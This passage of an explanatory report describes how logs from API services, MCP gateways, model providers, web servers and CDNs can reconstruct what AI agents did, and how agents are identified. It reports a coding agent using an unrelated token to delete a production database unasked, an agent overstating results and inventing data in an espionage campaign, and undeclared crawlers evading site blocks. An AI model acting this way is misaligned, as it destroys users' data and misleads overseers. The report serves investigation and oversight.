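Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Checking this would require counting the changes made by agents and by people, and how many of each caused incidents. Audit logs could supply these counts only if agents' direct commands were reliably marked as coming from agents.

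## Logs kept by API, tool and model providers

Agents act on most online services through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Up to three organisations may log such a request: the service that carries it out, the operator of the tool server or gateway that passes it on, and the provider whose model initiated it.

### One call in three logs

In this invented example, a hotel tells its agent to cancel 40 bookings because a wing is closing. The agent calls the cancel_bookings tool on an MCP server, which passes the request to a booking company's API. The clocks on all these systems show the same time.

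| Time | Log | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | Model provider | Model reply under key …3f: call cancel_bookings with 40 booking numbers |
| 09:00:01 | Gateway | User hotel-ops called cancel_bookings, request ID 7 |
| 09:00:02 | Booking company | Request req_81 from client hotel-mcp, status 202, created job_55 |
| 09:00:31 | Agent trace | Tool call timed out after 30 seconds |
| 09:00:44 | Booking company | job_55 completed: 38 bookings cancelled, 2 refused |
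| 09:00:50 | Model provider | Prompt contains the timeout error; model replies that the cancellation failed |

The agent reported a failure, but 38 guests lost their rooms. The model provider's log is evidence that the model requested the cancellations, and the gateway's log is evidence that somebody with the hotel's credentials made the call. Only the booking company's log shows what happened to the bookings, but it doesn't show that a model was involved, because hotel-mcp is only the name of the program that sent the request.

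### Accepted and completed requests

An API service usually gives each request a *request ID* and returns it with the reply. If the harness saved the ID, the service's staff can use it to find the matching log entry. The log may also contain a *client ID*, which identifies the application, and a reference to the access token, which shows which account authorised the request but not which run made it.

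The *status code* is a number that summarizes the service's response to a request. Codes in the 200s mean the service accepted the request, codes in the 400s mean it found a problem with the request, and codes in the 500s mean something failed on the server. Code 202 means the service has accepted the request but not finished the work. Services often use it for *asynchronous jobs*, which run in the background while the client checks back for the result.

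| Entry | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Status 200 | The service answered normally | Whether the body of the reply contains an error |
| Status 202 with a job ID | The service took on the job | Whether the job ran |
| Job "completed" | The job ran to its end | Whether every item succeeded |
| Cancellation acknowledged | The service received the request to stop | Whether it stopped in time |
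| Timeout in the agent trace | The client stopped waiting | Whether the service finished |

MCP has an optional extension called Tasks for long jobs. A server must save a task before it replies with the task's ID, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation, so an ID in the agent trace is good evidence that the task existed. The outcome is harder to establish because, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains, a task counts as "completed" even if the tool returned an error, and a task can still finish after the server has acknowledged a request to cancel it.

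### How a timeout hides a success

The hotel's false report of failure could arise even if every program followed the MCP rules:

1. The client sets a time limit, here 30 seconds, as the Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) recommends for every request.
2. When the limit passes, the client closes the connection, which the MCP server must treat as a cancellation. The server should stop work, but may carry on if it cannot cancel the request.
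3. The MCP server stops waiting for job_55. Unless its developer wrote code to pass the cancellation on, the booking company never hears of it and finishes the job.
4. If a reply arrives late, the client should ignore it, so the success never reaches the agent trace.

According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a client that loses its connection can no longer resume the old reply and has to send the request again under a new ID. In the example, the second job would find 38 bookings already cancelled and might return 38 errors, making the reported failure more convincing. If the agent had been making bookings, the retry might have created 40 duplicates, unless the service used idempotency keys to recognise repeats.

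Investigators should therefore check which program wrote an error message, because a timeout written by the client is not evidence that the service failed. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) asks developers to make local errors, such as a client's timeout, impossible to mistake for errors from the server, but it does not yet define codes for them.

### Tool servers and gateways

The current MCP specification, dated July 28, 2026, leaves most record-keeping optional. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that clients log tool use for audits. But the client is usually part of the agent's harness, so its log is not independent of the agent and may have the same gaps as the trace. *Tools* requires servers to validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs, but not to keep a log.

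The Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026) describes messages that a server may send to the client, but only if the client asks for them in that request. The client can save or discard these messages, so the feature is not an audit log. The July revision deprecated it and directs developers to OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what programs do, or, for servers on the same machine, to the program's error output, which is lost unless something saves it.

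The revision also removed session IDs, which had linked calls from the same client. The remaining request ID only has to differ from the IDs of the sender's other unanswered requests, so a busy server may receive thousands of requests with the ID 7. Clients can report their own name, but the protocol does not verify it. The most useful identifier is the optional *trace context*, which can follow a call from the agent's software through the MCP server to the services that the server calls (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

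A gateway sits between agents and several tool servers, so it can log calls to servers that keep no logs, but it often leaves out the calls' arguments. Cloudflare's *New MCP Portal Logs dataset and new fields across multiple Logpush datasets* (2026) lists fields for the user, address, time, tool and success of a call, but none for its arguments. Such a record could show that the hotel's agent cancelled bookings, but not which ones.

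The open-source gateway described in MCP Gateway Registry's *Audit Logging* also omits arguments, and by default deletes records after seven days. It writes each entry after sending the response and might not log cancelled requests. The client cancelled the hotel's call, so its entry could be missing from the gateway's log even though the job succeeded.

Other products keep more. Aptible logs every call through its gateway and stores the arguments encrypted. Zscaler's *Tool-Call Audit Logging* describes an MCP server that logs arguments with sensitive values removed, but only if the operator turns this on.

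Even a simple proxy can now log which tool an agent called without parsing the message. The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* requires clients that use MCP over the web to copy the tool's name into a header, which the proxy can read. The server must reject the request if the header and the message don't match, so the name is reliable for any request that a compliant server accepted.

Gateways miss calls that bypass them, such as direct requests from an agent's command line. Cloudflare notes that proxies also miss calls to a tool server on the agent's own machine and traffic outside the company's network.

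### What model providers can supply

A provider's *usage records* typically contain the time, model, API key and token count for each request, or totals for a period. They can show that an agent was active, but not what it was doing.

Stored outputs show the model's tool calls and their arguments, but not whether the calls were carried out. AWS's *Use a tool to complete an Amazon Bedrock model response* explains that in most uses of Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models, the customer's code carries out the call. Bedrock can also run a tool itself through a function the customer has registered. The provider may then have a record of the call, but an investigator still needs the affected system's record to establish what the call did.

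Stored prompts can be more useful than outputs for filling a gap. The harness usually resends the conversation, so the next prompt contains the latest tool result. In the invented trace with entries 216 to 218 missing, the prompt that produced entry 219 should contain the 14,800 missing tokens. The agent cannot alter the provider's copy, but the text came from the harness, so if the harness shortened or misreported a result, the copy has the same fault. If the harness crashed before sending the last result, the provider never received it.

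If the operator exports records through a provider's compliance interface for enterprise customers, an investigator should check whether that interface covers API traffic or only the provider's chat products. The provider normally keeps usage totals for billing, even under a zero-retention contract.

### The 2025 espionage report

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) reconstructed an operation mainly from what the company could see as the model provider. Anthropic attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. The company detected it in mid-September and spent ten days mapping it. It concluded that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

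Anthropic based its estimate that software did 80 to 90% of the work on the number, speed and pattern of requests. At its peak, the activity involved thousands of requests, at several operations per second. This is strong evidence that software was driving the operation, because a person could not type that fast. It is weaker evidence for the 80 to 90% figure, because Anthropic did not explain how it measured shares of the work, and one human decision about a target may matter more than a thousand automated requests.

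Anthropic also noted that the model received far more data than it produced as text, and took this as confirmation that the model was analysing stolen information. But a harness that resends the conversation with every request produces the same pattern on almost any long task. Anthropic did not say whether it had allowed for this.

Counting the successes Claude reported would have given too high a number of successful attacks, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and presented public information as a critical discovery. Anthropic said it had validated "a handful of successful intrusions" but did not say how, and acknowledged that it could see only the use of Claude. The targets' own logs would be the natural place to confirm an intrusion, but Anthropic published none.

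Several security specialists objected to the lack of evidence in Anthropic's report. Heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that Kevin Beaumont criticised Anthropic for publishing no *indicators of compromise*, the traces of an attack that other organisations can look for in their own systems. Daniel Card called Anthropic's report a "marketing stunt". PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* says that Dan Tentler, a co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs that verified the campaign.

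Anthropic's Jacob Klein told CyberScoop that he could not divulge all the information that pointed to China. Secrecy about attribution may be reasonable, but it does not explain why Anthropic withheld every indicator. Outsiders therefore have to trust Anthropic on the number of intrusions and the degree of autonomy, though the omission is no reason to think that the campaign did not happen.

### The PocketOS deletion

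On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He wrote that the agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a credentials problem. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the database. Crane asked the agent why it had done this and published its answer. Mahmoud Abdelwahab later gave Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

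| Point | The agent's account | Railway's account |
|---|---|---|
| Action | It deleted a volume without being asked | The API carried out an authenticated volumeDelete request |
| Reason | It guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment | The agent saw deletion as a step toward fixing something unrelated |
| Safeguards | It broke rules in its instructions | The token gave access to the whole account, and the API deleted at once |
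| Outcome | Deleting a volume is irreversible | Railway recovered the data |

Crane and Railway agree on the action and published the same command. Their agreement about the reason is weaker evidence, because Railway probably took its explanation from what Crane had published. Railway's API received a command and a token, neither of which records why the agent acted. The agent wrote its own explanation after the deletion, in reply to a question, so Cursor's trace from before the deletion would be better evidence of the reason.

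Nothing in the command identifies the sender as an agent. Abdelwahab wrote that the API treated it like a request from a person's command line or an automated job. The command went to a general address, and the word volumeDelete appeared only in the body of the message. A log that kept only the address and status code might therefore show the same line for this deletion as for a harmless query.

The agent was wrong about the outcome, and so was Crane at first. According to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deletes its backups. More than 30 hours after the deletion, the company could not tell him whether recovery was possible. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane helped customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and email confirmations. Railway later explained that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable in its interface, and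 that the company also keeps disaster backups at another site.

A volume can disappear from the customer's view while the provider still has the data. An investigator should ask the provider whether "deleted" means hidden from the customer or erased, and which deletion policy applied on the day of the incident. Before the incident, Railway delayed deletions made through its dashboard by 48 hours, but not those made through its API. It has since added the same delay to the API, so customers can now undo a volumeDelete request for 48 hours after it succeeds.

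## Web server and CDN logs: what a browsing agent requested and received

When a service has no API, an agent can use its website, either by operating a browser or by calling a tool that fetches pages and extracts the text. The main outside record is then the web server's *access log*, which normally has one line for each request the server answered.

Page fetches by AI assistants and traffic from browsers operated by agents are both growing fast. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, cite Cloudflare's finding that page fetches triggered by questions to AI assistants grew more than 15-fold on its network during 2025. Pogorelec (2026), in *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*, reports figures from DataDome, which sells protection against bots. On DataDome's network, requests from browsers operated by agents rose from 12.5 million in August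 2026 to 58.2 million in September, partly because Meta released Muse, a personal agent with its own browser in the cloud. In a sample of Muse's requests, 8.9% went to sensitive pages such as logins and payments, and 81% of those (about 7% of the sample) were for forms. The figures don't show how many forms Muse submitted.

### An access-log line, field by field

The log lines in this section are invented. They come from a website where traders apply for a stall at a street market. Here is one in the default format of nginx, a widely used web server:

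| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Client address | 198.51.100.23 | The network address that connected to the server |
| Identity | - | An old field that servers no longer use |
| User | - | The name given at the server's own password prompt |
| Time | 12/Nov/2026:15:20:07 +0000 | When the server handled the request |
| Request | GET /apply HTTP/1.1 | The method, the path and the protocol version |
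| Status | 200 | The server answered normally |
| Body bytes | 18291 | The size of the page as sent, after any compression |
| Referrer | market.example/stalls | The page that linked here, according to the client |
| User agent | Mozilla/5.0 … | The client's description of itself |

The server observes the client's address, the time of the request, and the status and size of the response. The client supplies the rest of the log entry, and can make up the referrer and user agent. Red Hat's *LogFormat* notes that the user field is usually a hyphen. Someone who logs in through an ordinary web form won't appear in that field, because the site tracks them with a cookie.

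The timestamp in a lighttpd log marks the end of the request, while some other servers record its start. For a page that takes 20 seconds to load, the two timestamps differ by 20 seconds.

### From the browser to the origin server

On a site with a CDN, a request can stop at any of three points:

1. The browser checks its own cache. If it has a copy that is still valid, it sends nothing, and no server logs anything.
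2. Otherwise, the browser sends the request to the CDN, which may block it, answer it from its own cache or forward it. The CDN can log the request in each case.
3. The *origin server*, the site's own machine, receives only what the CDN forwards. Its log may contain the CDN's address instead of the client's, unless somebody has set it up to record the original.

Cloudflare's logs can contain separate status codes for the CDN's response and the origin's, as the field list in RunReveal's *Cloudflare HTTP Logs* shows. They also have a cache status. "Hit" means that the CDN answered from its cache. "Dynamic" means only that the request was not eligible for caching, for example because the firewall blocked it, as Cloudflare's *HTTP requests* explains. A status code from the origin is therefore better evidence than "dynamic" that the request reached the origin.

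The client may also receive something different from what the origin sent. Chen and colleagues ran two test websites, one behind Cloudflare and one without a CDN, and deliberately cut off some responses partway. The AI services' fetchers received an incomplete page from the site without a CDN, while Cloudflare replaced the other site's page with its own error.

### Six lines from one form submission

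An agent applies for a stall, and the CDN logs six requests from its browser:

| Line | Time | Request | Status | Body bytes | Cache status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15:20:07 | GET /apply | 200 | 18,291 | Hit |
| 2 | 15:20:07 | GET /form.css | 200 | 6,120 | Hit |
| 3 | 15:20:08 | GET /form.js | 200 | 41,877 | Hit |
| 4 | 15:20:41 | POST /apply | 303 | 0 | Dynamic |
| 5 | 15:20:41 | GET /thanks?ref=5512 | 200 | 7,304 | Dynamic |
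| 6 | 15:20:42 | GET /api/applications/5512 | 200 | 96 | Dynamic |

Line 1 is evidence that a client requested the form and that the CDN sent an 18,291-byte page. Lines 2 and 3 record requests for the form's stylesheet and script. These requests suggest that the client was a browser, since a simple fetch tool would usually request only the page.

In line 4, the client sent data to the form's address, and the server replied with status 303, which redirects the client to another page. Many sites redirect after a successful submission and show the form again, with status 200, if an entry is invalid. The 303 therefore suggests that the site accepted the application, but some sites also redirect to an error page when a submission fails.

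The new address in line 5 contains a reference number, which makes acceptance more likely. In line 6, a script on the confirmation page requested the application's status. The 96-byte reply could have contained either "received" or "rejected".

Only the site's database can show whether the site saved application 5512, what the agent entered, and whether anyone has since changed or cancelled it. The access log supplies the application number needed to look up the record.

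The origin's log would contain only lines 4 to 6, as though somebody had submitted the form without opening it. An investigator with only that log might wrongly conclude that a script had sent the data directly.

### Page views and log lines that don't match

An agent can view pages without leaving a line in the log. When it goes back to an earlier page, the browser may show a saved copy. A *single-page application* loads once and then uses scripts to change what is on the screen, so an agent could go through five screens while the log contains one page request and a few data requests. Some sites put the name of the screen after a # in the address, and browsers never send that part to the server.

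Busy sites may also log only a sample of requests. The most important entry, the submission, is then likely to be missing.

The log can also contain requests for pages that nobody viewed. Browsers sometimes *prefetch* a page, loading it in case the visitor opens it next. Chrome marks these requests with a header, but the default log format leaves it out. Scripts on an open page can send requests in the background. A page that checks for messages every 30 seconds adds 20 lines to the log in ten minutes, even if the agent has moved on to another task.

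Counting log lines can also be misleading for fetch tools, because one question can produce several requests. Chen and colleagues found that xAI's search tool sent a median of six requests per question, many of them at the same time, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's sent one.

For a form, the most important thing the log leaves out is usually the request body, which contains what the visitor typed. Many sites have good reason not to log it, since it can include passwords and card numbers. A complete application and an empty one could therefore produce the same line 4. If a form uses GET instead of POST, the browser puts the entries in the address, which the log normally records.

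### Search tools that answer from a stored copy

A search tool can answer from a copy of a page that its provider saved earlier, so that the site receives no request at all. Chen and colleagues tested this between September and November 2026:

1. They put several unguessable codes on each page of their test websites.
2. They asked an AI service for one of the codes, which made it fetch the page.
3. They then asked for a different code on the same page, from another account.
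4. They checked the access log. A correct answer without a new request meant that the service had reused its copy.

The search tools in OpenAI's, Anthropic's and xAI's APIs reused a stored copy of the page in every completed trial. Another customer's earlier question may therefore have triggered the logged request that retrieved the page an agent used in its answer.

The researchers measured how old the copies were by asking the services for the current value of eight public counters, such as the number of blocks in a blockchain, every 45 minutes for about three days. On most of the counters, Google's median answer was almost current. OpenAI's was about an hour old, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven. Websites can send a header that limits how long others may reuse a page, but the services largely ignored it. From October 17, however, Anthropic fetched the researchers' own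 pages again each time if they were marked "no-store", which suggests that these results may not hold for long.

The harness's settings can show whether to expect a request in the site's log. OpenAI lets developers choose between live search, which is the default, and search of saved pages. By default, AWS answers Bedrock web searches from a snapshot of the web stored on its own systems. Google's *URL context* describes a tool that tries Google's index first and visits the site only if the page isn't in the index.

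If the agent used Anthropic's tool, the trace may also contain the time of the original fetch. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* lists this field as retrieved_at, and Chen and colleagues found it accurate to within about a minute. An investigator should search the site's log around that time, not the time of the agent's call. The search should omit tracking parameters such as utm_content and fbclid from the address, because the tool removed them before fetching the page.

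OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* warns that results may not include the time when OpenAI saved a page, and advises against using the results as evidence of what a page said at a particular moment.

Models sometimes fetch no pages for answers that appear to be based on a web search. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) examined about 14,000 conversations with models that could search the web, and found that 34% of Gemini's responses and 24% of GPT-4o's came without an explicit fetch of any online content.

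### What status 200 leaves open

An agent that received status 200 may not have received the page it requested. Some bot-protection systems use the same status when they send a *challenge page*, which tests whether the visitor is human. The log line then looks the same as the real page's, except for the response size.

Bot challenges may be less common than expected. Rijo (2026) reports in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* that 65.3% of 21,491 sites let through all ten of DataDome's automated test visitors. DataDome has a commercial interest in finding weak protection, but if the figure is roughly right, a challenge page is not the first explanation to try on most sites.

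A site can also vary a page by the visitor's country, login or past behaviour, or because it is testing two designs. It may send decoy text to visitors it suspects of being bots. A few sites have a version meant for AI. Chen and colleagues found that 12 of 776 popular homepages returned Markdown, a simple text format, but only if the request asked for it. The default access log doesn't record the header that asks for Markdown.

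### Recovering the page the agent received

Suppose the trader later wants the stall fee back. The site's owner replies that the form warned that fees were non-refundable, and can show that the warning went live at 15:05, 15 minutes before the agent opened the form. An investigator could check this as follows:

1. Collect every version of the form that might have been in use from the site's revision history, and recreate each one with that day's data and settings.
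2. Compress each version as the server would have done, and compare its size with the log. In this example, the form comes to 18,291 bytes without the warning and 18,402 with it. Line 1 has 18,291, so the agent probably received the old version.
3. Look for an explanation. Line 1 was a cache hit, so the CDN was probably still sending out a copy it had saved before 15:05.
4. Look for copies in a web archive, such as the Internet Archive. These can confirm the old version's wording, but the archive made its own request and may have received a different page from the agent's.

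The logged response size is more useful for ruling out versions of a page than for identifying the one the agent received, because two versions can have the same size. A page that includes the time or a random security code may also vary by a few bytes with each request. The investigator has to compare sizes that were measured the same way. Guance's *CloudFlare LogPush* lists one field for the size of the body and another for all the bytes returned to the client, and the Apache web server has an option that includes headers in the count.

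An *ETag*, a label that a server can attach to a particular version of a page, is often better evidence than size. It may survive in the browser's cache or in a log with extra fields, but a CDN can remove it. On the test site behind Cloudflare, Chen and colleagues found that the ETag never reached the client, although the date of the last change did.

None of this works well for the confirmation page, which the site created for one visitor. A copy is most likely to be found on the agent's side, such as in a screenshot or a saved tool result.

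### From requested to used

People often say that an agent "read" a page when the evidence shows much less. It helps to separate five claims:

| Claim | Good evidence for it | What can go wrong next |
|---|---|---|
| The client requested the page | A line in the CDN's or origin's log | The server sends an error or another page |
| The server delivered it | Status 200, a plausible size and no broken connection | The client doesn't run the page's scripts |
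| The client rendered it | Requests that only the page's scripts would send, such as line 6 | The harness passes on only part of the page |
| The harness placed it in the model's context | The tool result in the trace, or a prompt the model provider stored | The model ignores it |
| The model used it | A detail in its output that it could only have got from this page | |

Web logs are good evidence for the first claim, fairly good for the second and only indirect for the third. They contain nothing about the last two.

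A client may disconnect partway through a response, so delivery can be uncertain. Apache can log whether the connection broke before the response was complete, but only if someone added that field to the log format beforehand.

Rendering matters because many sites use scripts to insert their main text. Chen and colleagues hid codes in scripts on some of their test pages. None of the three API search tools returned these codes, and none requested the separate script file that one version of the page needed. Such tools extract text without rendering the page, so a logged request from one of them is poor evidence that the model received anything a script would have added.

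A harness can also discard much of what the server delivered. In the same study, OpenAI's tool downloaded Markdown, XML, CSV and Word files but rejected them as unsupported. xAI's tool downloaded pages of up to 2 MB but returned only the codes in the first half megabyte. Anthropic's tool lets developers set a limit on length. In a small test that rhyannonjoy reported in *Key Findings for Claude’s Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*, a limit of 5,000 tokens cut a page off in its navigation links, before the tutorial began. *Fetch-then-Explore* (2026) describes a tool for research agents that visits a page and can return just a summary of what seems relevant to the agent's goal. An agent that works from screenshots receives only the part of the page that was on the screen.

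A fetch during a question doesn't prove that the answer used the fetched page. Chen and colleagues changed some pages and asked about them again. In about 60% of the follow-up questions, OpenAI's service fetched the new version but answered from the old one. The researchers suggest that the service answered from a stored copy and used the fetch to update it for the next question, though they could not see inside the system. A citation doesn't prove that the answer used the page either, since xAI's service cited the page in nearly every answer about popular homepages, including the 46% in which it said it could not read the page.

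The best evidence that the agent used a page is that it repeats a detail the model could hardly have known or guessed otherwise. If the agent told the trader that the application's reference number was 5512, the confirmation page, or at least its address, almost certainly reached the model.

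## Telling which agent made a web visit

The log of the stall application contains a network address and a user agent that begins "Mozilla/5.0". Neither is enough to establish that an agent filled in the form, let alone which company's agent it was. This table ranks the available signs from weakest to strongest as evidence of whose agent made a visit:

| Sign | What it measures | How it can misidentify the visitor |
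|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | The client's description of itself | Anyone can copy it, and many agents use Chrome's |
| TLS and HTTP fingerprints | The options the client offers when it opens an encrypted connection, and the order of its headers | An agent that operates Chrome can have the same fingerprint as a person using Chrome |
| Bot-management score | A security vendor's estimate of whether the visitor is automated | It can be wrong about people, and doesn't name an agent |
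| Behaviour on the page | Mouse movement, typing and scrolling | Other automated software can behave like an agent |
| Published address ranges | Whether the address is on a provider's list | Lists go out of date, and cloud platforms reassign addresses |
| Reverse DNS | Whether the address has a name in the provider's domain | The name may be missing, or may only identify the cloud platform |
| Cryptographic signature | Whether the holder of a published key signed the request | Someone may have stolen the key or reused the signature |

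For telling only whether a person or a program made the visit, behaviour is more useful than the IP address. A home IP address reveals little about this, but a form completed in 50 milliseconds is hard to attribute to a person.

A false user agent can have an innocent purpose. In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, Meunier and Major (2026) point out that an agent built on Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, may present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly. They also explain that address lists can be confusing because a cloud platform and an agent's provider may both publish the same address, with little to prove who was renting the machine. An investigator therefore needs the list from the day of the visit.

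In a reverse DNS check, the investigator looks up the name registered for the IP address, then looks up that name to see whether it leads back to the same address. The second lookup matters because whoever controls an address can register any name for it, including one in someone else's domain.

Bot-management vendors combine many signs into one score. Cloudflare's runs from 1 to 99, and a low score means the request was probably automated. The score may already reflect the user agent and IP address, so it isn't independent evidence. Investigators can ask the vendor which rule the request triggered, since the rule's name sometimes identifies the agent.

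### Agents in the cloud and in the user's own browser

ChatGPT Agent and Meta's Manus browse from their providers' servers, so the site receives requests from a data centre. Other agents, such as Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, operate a browser on the user's computer. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains that the model runs on the provider's servers and sends instructions to the browser, which sends the requests to the site. If the browser uses the customer's cookies, its requests may look just like those of a logged-in customer at their usual IP address.

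A local agent can also leave misleading records. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested seven agents on a website with Cloudflare's free AI bot controls turned on. Cloudflare blocked some requests that ClaudeBot and Perplexity-User sent from the providers' servers, but Claude and Comet finished their tasks in the local browser. An investigator who searched the site's log for "ClaudeBot" would find the blocked requests and could miss the local browser visit that completed the task.

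Of the seven agents, Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, which it lists in its directory of verified bots. The researchers count the other six as undetected. But Cloudflare designed these blocking controls mainly for crawlers, programs that collect pages in bulk, and it might have recognised an agent without blocking it.

### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that lets an agent sign its requests. It works as follows:

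1. The agent's provider creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a *key directory*, usually a file at a standard address on its own domain.
2. For each request, the agent's software assembles the text to sign. RFC 9421, the general standard for signing web messages, lets the signer choose which parts of a request to include. Web Bot Auth requires the site's host name or the full address of the page, the location of the key directory, a creation time, an expiry time, a *key ID* (a hash of the public key) and the tag "web-bot-auth".
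3. The software signs this text with the private key. It then adds three headers to the request: the signature, the list of what it covers and the location of the directory.
4. The website or its CDN fetches the directory, or uses a saved copy, and finds the key that matches the key ID.
5. It rebuilds the signed text from the request it received, then checks that the signature matches and has not expired.

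Until step 4, the directory's location is only the client's claim. The site also has to check that the key came from that directory. If it looks up keys by key ID alone, a client could sign with its own key, name another company's directory and have the request attributed to that company.

A valid signature proves that somebody with the private key signed those parts of a request. It doesn't identify the run or the user, because a provider may use one key for all its customers, and the draft advises against keys tied to individual people. It doesn't establish the agent's purpose either. However, agents can sign extra headers, so a provider could add a run number for investigators to look up later in the provider's traces.

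The signature may also cover less of the request than an investigator needs. If it covers only the host name and the required details, it is valid for any page on that site until it expires, and anyone who obtains a copy could reuse it. The draft recommends an expiry time of no more than 24 hours. Signing a hash of the request body is optional under the draft. Without that hash, a signature on the stall application would not prove what the agent typed into the form.

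Checking a signature months later can be difficult, because default access logs omit the three signature headers and providers remove old keys from their directories. The site should therefore save the headers and a copy of the directory, or at least the result of the original check. Meunier and Major write that a missing signature does not indicate whether a person or a program sent the request.

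The proposal is not yet a standard. In September 2026, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, issued the first version of its own draft. That draft replaced an individual draft by the same two authors, who work at Cloudflare and Google. Nati Elimelech's *web-bot-auth* lists April 30, 2026 as the group's deadline for submitting specifications for approval, so the work is late.

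Cloudflare verifies these signatures, and ChatGPT Agent was already signing requests in August 2025. Wang and colleagues report that the bot-protection companies DataDome and HUMAN now support them too, but that some agents do not sign their requests, including Comet, OpenAI's Atlas browser and the open-source agents Browser Use and Skyvern. All four run on the user's own computer, where the address is least helpful for identifying the agent.

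### Experiments on telling agents from people

When an agent does not identify itself, a site can try to recognise it from its behaviour. Two studies in 2026 tested this by training classifiers on recorded sessions:

| | FP-Agent | What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sessions | 7,000, from seven agents | 1,025, from Claude operating Chrome |
| Human sessions | 546, from 56 students | A sample from more than 14,000 recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs |
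| Features | 418 of the browser, 50 of behaviour | 17 of behaviour, 7 of the browser |
| Agents missed in the main test | None | None |
| People labelled as agents | None of about 109 | None of about 154 in each test |
| People labelled as ordinary bots | Not tested | 0.7% to 1.5%, depending on the classifier |

Wang and colleagues had agents and students book a flight, shop and post in a forum on a test website. The agents' pointers jumped straight to each target, while people's moved continuously. Some agents pasted text or filled in whole fields at once, and those that typed did so with only milliseconds between keys. Browser features, such as screen size and fonts, were less useful by themselves. Atlas, Claude and Browser Use had identical browser fingerprints on the same Mac, and a classifier that used only these features had an average precision of 88% and recall of 84%. (Precision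 is the share of sessions given a label that deserved it, and recall is the share of sessions deserving a label that got it.)

The classifier produced no false positives among 109 human sessions, but its true false-positive rate could still be nearly 3%, even if the sessions were independent. If the rate were only 1% and a site had 99,000 human visits and 1,000 agent visits, the classifier would flag 990 human visits along with all 1,000 agent visits, so about half of the flagged visits would be human.

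The classifier also did worse on unfamiliar tasks. When the researchers trained it on behaviour in two tasks and tested it on the third, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from over 0.99 to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser features raised it above 0.93. This gain may not hold on real sites, because the local agents ran on a few laboratory machines while the students used their own. An agent in a customer's browser would often share that customer's fingerprint.

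The other study, *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026), first tested four classifiers that could only choose between "human" and "bot". Three of them labelled 30% to 39% of agent sessions as human, and the fourth labelled every agent session as a bot. The study then added "agent" as a third label and included agent sessions in the training data, after which the classifiers identified every agent.

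The human data is the study's main weakness. People solving CAPTCHAs used only a mouse, while the agent also typed, scrolled and moved between pages, so a classifier might have learned to recognise the task rather than the agent. Choudhary and colleagues removed the features most closely tied to the task, and the classifiers still found every agent. That check is useful, but the classifiers could still have relied on differences in how the two sets of sessions were recorded.

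The researchers concluded that their classifiers had detected Playwright, the software that operated the browser, and not the AI's reasoning. An ordinary test script that uses Playwright might therefore look like an agent. A site can also use mouse movements and keystrokes only if it recorded them at the time, because they don't appear in an access log.

Behaviour might still help distinguish an agent from a customer when they share a login. *SoK* (2025), a survey of web tracking, describes mouse and typing patterns as reliable enough to distinguish users and to keep checking who is at the keyboard. A site that has recorded a customer's patterns might notice when an agent takes over, though the survey lists the effect of AI agents on these methods as an open problem.

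### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of disguising its crawlers. Customers had complained that Perplexity could still get their content after they had blocked its two declared crawlers. Corral, Singhal and colleagues, in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, describe Cloudflare's test:

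1. They bought new domains that no search engine had indexed and put websites on them.
2. They added a robots.txt file, which tells crawlers which pages to stay away from, and made it forbid all automated access. They also set firewall rules to block the declared crawlers.
3. They asked Perplexity questions about the sites, and it answered with details of their content.
4. They examined the requests and found a visitor that identified itself as Chrome on a Mac and used addresses outside Perplexity's published range.

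When Cloudflare repeated the test with ChatGPT, ChatGPT's fetcher read robots.txt and stopped. Cloudflare estimated that the undeclared crawler sent 3 to 6 million requests a day across its network, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared one. Cloudflare's bot-management system scored all the undeclared activity it observed as automated, but the score could not identify the company responsible.

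Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused it with BrowserBase, a cloud browser service. TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools* reports Perplexity's claim that it used BrowserBase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day, which would be at most 1.5% of the traffic in dispute. Perplexity also argued that an assistant fetching a page to answer a user's question is not a crawler. iTnews' *Cloudflare and Perplexity slug it out over alleged AI bot block evasion* quotes Perplexity calling Cloudflare's systems "fundamentally inadequate" for telling assistants from threats.

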